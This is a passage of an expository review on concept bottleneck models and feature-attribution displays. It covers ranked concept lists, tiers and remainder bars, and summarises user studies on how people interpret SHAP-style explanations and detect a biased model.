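*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds the cut-off into the score. For each concept, the model multiplies the image's activation by that of a text label, such as "gorilla". The score is the sum of only the n largest products. On four image collections, the model averages about four points below CLIP, the opaque model it builds on, or ten points below when neither has trained on those collections.

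Concepts outside the list can still affect the score, because the formula divides the sum by the overall size of both sets of activations. Suppose an image activates two concepts at 2 and 1, and the model counts only the largest product. A label with activations of 2 and 0 scores 4/(√5 × 2), or 0.89. A label with activations of 2 and 1 scores 4/(√5 × √5), or 0.80. The second concept lowers the second label's score even though it isn't on the list for either label.

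Completeness has other limits. The 95% threshold uses absolute values, as Steerling-8B's coverage figure does, so when large terms nearly cancel, a list can meet the threshold even if its terms sum to the opposite sign from the full score. In a model with many classes, a complete list for the winning class also omits concepts that contributed only to the runner-up's score. If these two classes each have five concepts of their own, the difference between their scores has ten terms.

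A short list doesn't make the concept names trustworthy either. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that a low NEC would limit leakage, but a layer of random, untrained concepts still classified 68.9% of birds correctly at an NEC of 5. The label-free model scored 53.5% and their own model, VLG-CBM, scored 75.8%. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in VLG-CBM with random words, and the random-word version nearly matched the original classifier while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The method had labelled each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class.

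### Displays with ties and a remainder

Designers can also leave the model unchanged and show where the list is uncertain or incomplete. One way is to replace ranks with tiers. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the example of a decision tree that predicts diabetes. They ask how much each SHAP value could change if the training data had included two more patients with unknown diagnoses. For instance, if 20 of the 50 patients at the end of one branch had diabetes, adding two more patients would put the proportion between 20/52 and 22/52.

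For one patient whom the tree classified as healthy, the size of the SHAP value was 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The display can therefore put glucose and body mass index together in the top tier, with age below them. The tie may be too cautious, because it comes from comparing separate intervals. Zhu and colleagues recommend calculating the range of the difference between two features, but leave a detailed study for later.

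Tiers can't always represent the test results. A boundary between tiers is justified only if every concept above it clearly beats every concept below it. In the auditor's table of four concepts, no boundary meets this condition, although three of the six comparisons are settled. Rank intervals preserve that information, so they are a better choice when only some comparisons are settled.

Designers can also combine near-duplicate concepts into one bar, since the total is usually more stable than its parts. They can add another bar for everything not shown. Srivastava and colleagues criticise other models for attributing much of a decision to a bar called "Sum of other features", because users can't inspect it. That is a reason to improve the model, since removing the bar would only hide the problem.

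One bar for the remainder can itself conceal large terms that cancel, so it is better to show the positive and negative parts separately. Suppose the screener gains the concept "urgent wording" and 500 minor concepts. For one message, the display could look like this:

| | Contribution to this score | Range of ranks when refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (2 concepts) | +1.8 | 1–2 |
| Payment request | +1.5 | 1–2 |
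| Known sender | −1.2 | 3 |
| Other concepts that raise the score | +0.9 | |
| Other concepts that lower the score | −1.4 | |
| Constant | −1.0 | |
| Score | 0.6 | |

The middle column is exact for the deployed screener, while the last column describes what other training samples might have produced. The display needs to distinguish the two, or a reader may think "urgency" and "payment request" contributed equally to this score. The minor concepts lower the score by a net of only 0.5, but those that lower it have a larger combined effect than "known sender". If the remainder were large enough to reverse the decision, the display should warn the reader that the named concepts alone don't explain it.

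## What people conclude from a displayed ranking

A display with tied ranks and a bar for the remainder can be correct in every detail and still leave an overseer with a false belief about the model. Researchers can find out what readers conclude only by showing them explanations and testing what they believe about the model.

Bogani and colleagues ran two such studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow. The researchers used a six-concept model for the emails and a similar model for the sparrows. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update.

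| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the model would have scored 80%. With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than alone, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group.

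The overall figures in the email study understate how much the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The averages imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the other emails, so the benefit came from the model's mistakes. Because the model got only a fifth of the emails wrong, the 13-point gain adds less than three points overall. At the model's normal accuracy of 92.3%, it would add only one. The 13-point gain matters more than the overall gain to an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes. But it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong.

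The bird study didn't replicate this finding. People with fixed concepts were right on 90% of the birds that the model classified correctly, compared with 74% for people working alone. The averages imply that they were right on only about half of the birds that the model got wrong, compared with roughly 70% for people working alone. That gap wasn't significant, but it gives no reason to think that the concepts made the model's errors easier to spot.

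Being able to change concepts helped with birds but not with emails. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird concepts and only 5% of the correct ones, and they were more accurate when they changed something (88%) than when they didn't (79%). With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and accuracy didn't improve. It is easier to check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone". About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the bird group's accuracy to 86%, significantly better than with the answer only, although people who chose to experiment may have been more motivated.

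Participants in both studies saw six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one. They saw no weights, contributions or order of importance, so neither study tests a ranking. The studies are evidence that named concepts can help people, but they can't show whether a list of contributions would be more or less helpful.

### Agreement and accuracy

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 104 people to play Blackjack with advice from a concept model. Some players saw only the suggested move. Others also saw concepts, such as their card total, and some of those players could adjust the concepts with sliders. Players who adjusted concepts chose the model's move more often (87% compared with 77%) but were not significantly more accurate.

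The concepts themselves did seem to help. With the better of two models, accuracy was 91.0% for players who saw concepts and 84.6% for those who saw only the suggested move. With the worse model, it was 81.4% and 78.1%. The reported p-value for this improvement is 0.042, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether concepts help. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The results on agreement also come from one-tailed tests, so all these results are tentative.

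In the same paper, 12 skin specialists each diagnosed ten images using a model that was right on seven of them. When a specialist adjusted a concept, their diagnosis matched the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they didn't. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, because 66% is closer to the model's 70% accuracy.

That inference is weak because specialists can agree with the model at the right rate but on the wrong cases. If the model is right on seven images out of ten, a specialist who agrees with it on seven could score anywhere from 40%, by accepting its three errors and rejecting three correct answers, to 100%, by accepting only its correct answers. The specialists who adjusted concepts were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, so the adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy. Specialists may also have adjusted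 concepts mainly when they already doubted the model.

### Seeing the weights of a linear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing a linear explanation. Across its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in people's answers came from the display.

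In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed best, which is good evidence that a short linear explanation helps people understand what a model will do. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. This made them less accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model did better on average than the participants who adjusted its predictions.

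The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed $1,050,000 and the prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who hadn't seen them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, found the same result.

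The later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause. In the third, people estimated each price before they learned anything about the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its errors better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, people saw a note identifying certain apartments as unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Similarly, a reviewer of flagged emails could judge each message before opening the explanation, and the software could mark messages unlike those the model was trained on.

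The display in these experiments listed features and coefficients but didn't sort contributions by size. A sorted list would have made the $1,050,000 hard to miss, which might have led more people to question it. Sorting might also have made the prediction look better justified.

### Reading a contribution as advice

Many readers take a feature's contribution as advice on what to change. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. When shown a SHAP chart, all nine could say which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also treated the sign of a feature's contribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature's value changed. One assumed that any feature with a negative contribution must have a low value, and concluded that "we need to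 increase them".

The email screener shows why this fails. Suppose we use centred contributions, and compare "known sender" in the flagged message with "payment request" in another message that doesn't ask for money:

| Concept | Weight | Activation | Average | Centred contribution | Effect of raising the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Score falls |
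| Payment request | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | Score rises |

The bars would look identical, so a reader needs the weight, or the activation and its average, to tell whether the score would rise or fall. A designer can easily add these values to the display for a linear model, but the credit model was a neural network, which has no single weight per feature.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, half with SHAP charts and half with curves showing how the score changes with one feature. For each question, participants could choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Some people saw only the chart and a short note. Others first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the chart, and a third group used a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that did answer the question. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. These are the results for the SHAP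 charts:

| Preparation | Correct when the chart held the answer | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without a chatbot, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that the chart couldn't answer. With one, their accuracy rose on both the unanswerable and the answerable questions, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. Part of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about six more minutes on the study. Even the best-prepared group missed a third of the unanswerable questions.

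More charts may not fix the problem. In the interviews, participants also saw a dashboard whose charts together answered every question. Several settled on one favourite chart and used the others to confirm what they already believed. Charts that are easy to understand may be riskier. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were more likely to read too much into explanations they understood well. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the decision, were harder to understand but misled fewer people.

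### Contributions mistaken for causes

Published research contains similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of claim from applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the phenomenon being studied. According to the paper, all three require strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

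For a linear final layer, the first claim can be defended as a claim about that layer if the speaker names a reference value. Setting "time pressure" to zero in the flagged email reverses the decision, and we can know this without assuming anything about fraud. The second claim is wrong even about the model, because "time pressure" contributes 1.8 at an activation of 0.9, while raising the activation by one unit would add its weight, 2.0. The third claim is about the world, so no contribution can establish it.

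Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them from leading journals. About 42.5% treated the scores, which describe a model, as evidence about relationships in the data. One study, for example, took SHAP scores as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer. The researchers who made this mistake had far more training than the participants in most user experiments, so expertise in a subject doesn't prevent it.

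The scores have some value for such purposes. Wang and colleagues simulated data with known relationships and found that the explanations often looked accurate on average. But some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because the features were correlated. The scores were more trustworthy when equally accurate models produced similar explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by other methods. For the screener, a high contribution from "time pressure" could be a reason to study how scammers write, but not a substitute for that study.

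### Chart type and trust

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of explaining the same loan model. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favoured men. For this comparison, 438 people each saw one kind of display for seven loan decisions. The researchers measured how well people understood the decisions, how biased they thought the model was, and how much they trusted it.

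| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: bars and a table of scores | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall: contributions as steps | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot: contributions along one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5: a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles: a chart for each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
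| Anchors: if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four displays that list contributions produced better comprehension than the other two, partly because the test asked which feature was most important and in which direction each one pushed the output. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the output changes as one feature varies, and aren't designed to show which feature matters most. Still, comprehension rose noticeably when the researchers added explicit values to these profiles in a controlled experiment.

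People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). The researchers' analysis suggests that better comprehension helped people notice the bias, which reduced their trust. Lower trust was therefore an appropriate response to this model. An evaluation that counted higher trust as success would have favoured the ceteris-paribus profiles, which ranked near the bottom on comprehension.

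The two SHAP charts display the same contributions, yet average trust differed by about six points. The waterfall ranks features by size, while the force plot separates those that raise the score from those that lower it. The charts also differ in shape, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of order. Kaufman and colleagues kept the ranking of features the same in every display, so they didn't test whether moving a feature up or down the list changes what people believe.

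Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared ways of displaying word scores from a model that really is a weighted sum. The model adds up a positive or negative score for each word in a restaurant review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Participants saw 20 examples, with the word scores shown as a heatmap, as bars or not at all, and then predicted the model's answers for new sentences. The study had 200 participants, only 25 in each version of the experiment.

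Heatmaps made people feel better able to predict the model than bars did, but neither display made their predictions significantly more accurate. People also trusted the model less with heatmaps than with bars or no explanation. Both displays showed the absolute size of each word's score but not its sign, so readers couldn't tell from the displays whether a word had made the review more positive or more negative. This may be one reason the explanations did little to help people predict the model.

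Schuff and colleagues suggest that a known misreading of bar charts may explain part of the difference between the charts. When a bar represents an average, people tend to think that values just inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above it. Readers of an explanation might therefore underestimate the scores that the bars represent. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the same mistake may not occur with contributions, because each one is a single exact number rather than an average.

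Readers can also misjudge importance scores shown by colouring text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), the length of a word and of its sentence affected how much importance participants thought the explanation gave the word. In the German version of the experiment, capital letters and the word's position in the sentence also had an effect. Participants' comments showed that they mixed their own view of a word's importance with the importance the colour was meant to show. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found several of these effects again with SHAP values, including those of word length and capital letters. These experiments tested words in running text, not lists of concepts, but a designer still can't assume that a long concept name and a short one with equal bars will look equally important.

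The number of items matters too. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer to see at most 32 concepts, even if the model uses more, but this doesn't show that people can use that many. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups, and their own price estimates were less accurate. Working out a price from eight coefficients is harder than scanning a list for something suspicious, so the useful length probably depends on the task.

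Some research finds that format matters less than having an explanation at all. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats with 213 people on tasks involving Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for good settings. Participants rated their own performance higher with every format, and the overall effort they reported didn't differ between formats. These results are self-reported, and practice may account for some of the improvement, but they do show that explanations need not feel like a burden.

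### Can readers recognise a biased model?

An auditor has to judge a whole model, but most participants in these experiments judged one email, bird or apartment at a time. A follow-up experiment by Kaufman and colleagues came closest to the auditor's task. One group saw explanations of the biased loan model, which recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Another group saw explanations of a model trained to treat the sexes and age groups similarly. The first group noticed more bias and trusted its model less, so the explanations helped people tell the two models apart.

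The effect on perceived bias was small, about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the biased model would report more bias than one who saw the fair model only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reviewer's impression is therefore far too unreliable to base a decision on.

Impressions also depended on things unrelated to the model's fairness. In another experiment, two groups saw the same model, one with simpler charts and the other with additional charts that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. The additional charts slightly reduced perceived bias and slightly raised trust, with almost no effect on comprehension. A vendor could therefore make a biased model look better without hiding any feature's contribution. People's expectations about their own loans mattered much more than the display.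 They trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one.

Two features of the loan study limit what it implies for the email screener. The bias involved sex, which had its own entry in the explanation. Nationality has no entry in the screener's list, so if it leaks into "time pressure", readers can't see it there. Some participants also considered even the fair model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. An auditor who reacted the same way would reject the first employer's hiring model from an earlier section, in which the term for sex corrects an unfair test.

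An auditor could therefore do well on every common measure and still approve a bad screener. Suppose nationality does leak into "time pressure" and the screener blocks some legitimate mail from foreign senders as a result. The auditor might read every bar correctly, agree with most decisions and classify most emails accurately, because few messages are affected. None of those results would show that the auditor had checked for unequal treatment.

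In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give reviewers several screeners, some sound and some with a planted fault, and count how many faulty ones they approve and how many sound ones they reject. Some faults should be visible in the contributions, and others only with additional evidence, such as a comparison of average scores by nationality. Researchers could vary the order and length of the list while keeping the models the same. They would also need to test trained auditors, since most participants in these studies were lay people. AI reviewers would need a separate test because they may not read charts the way people do.
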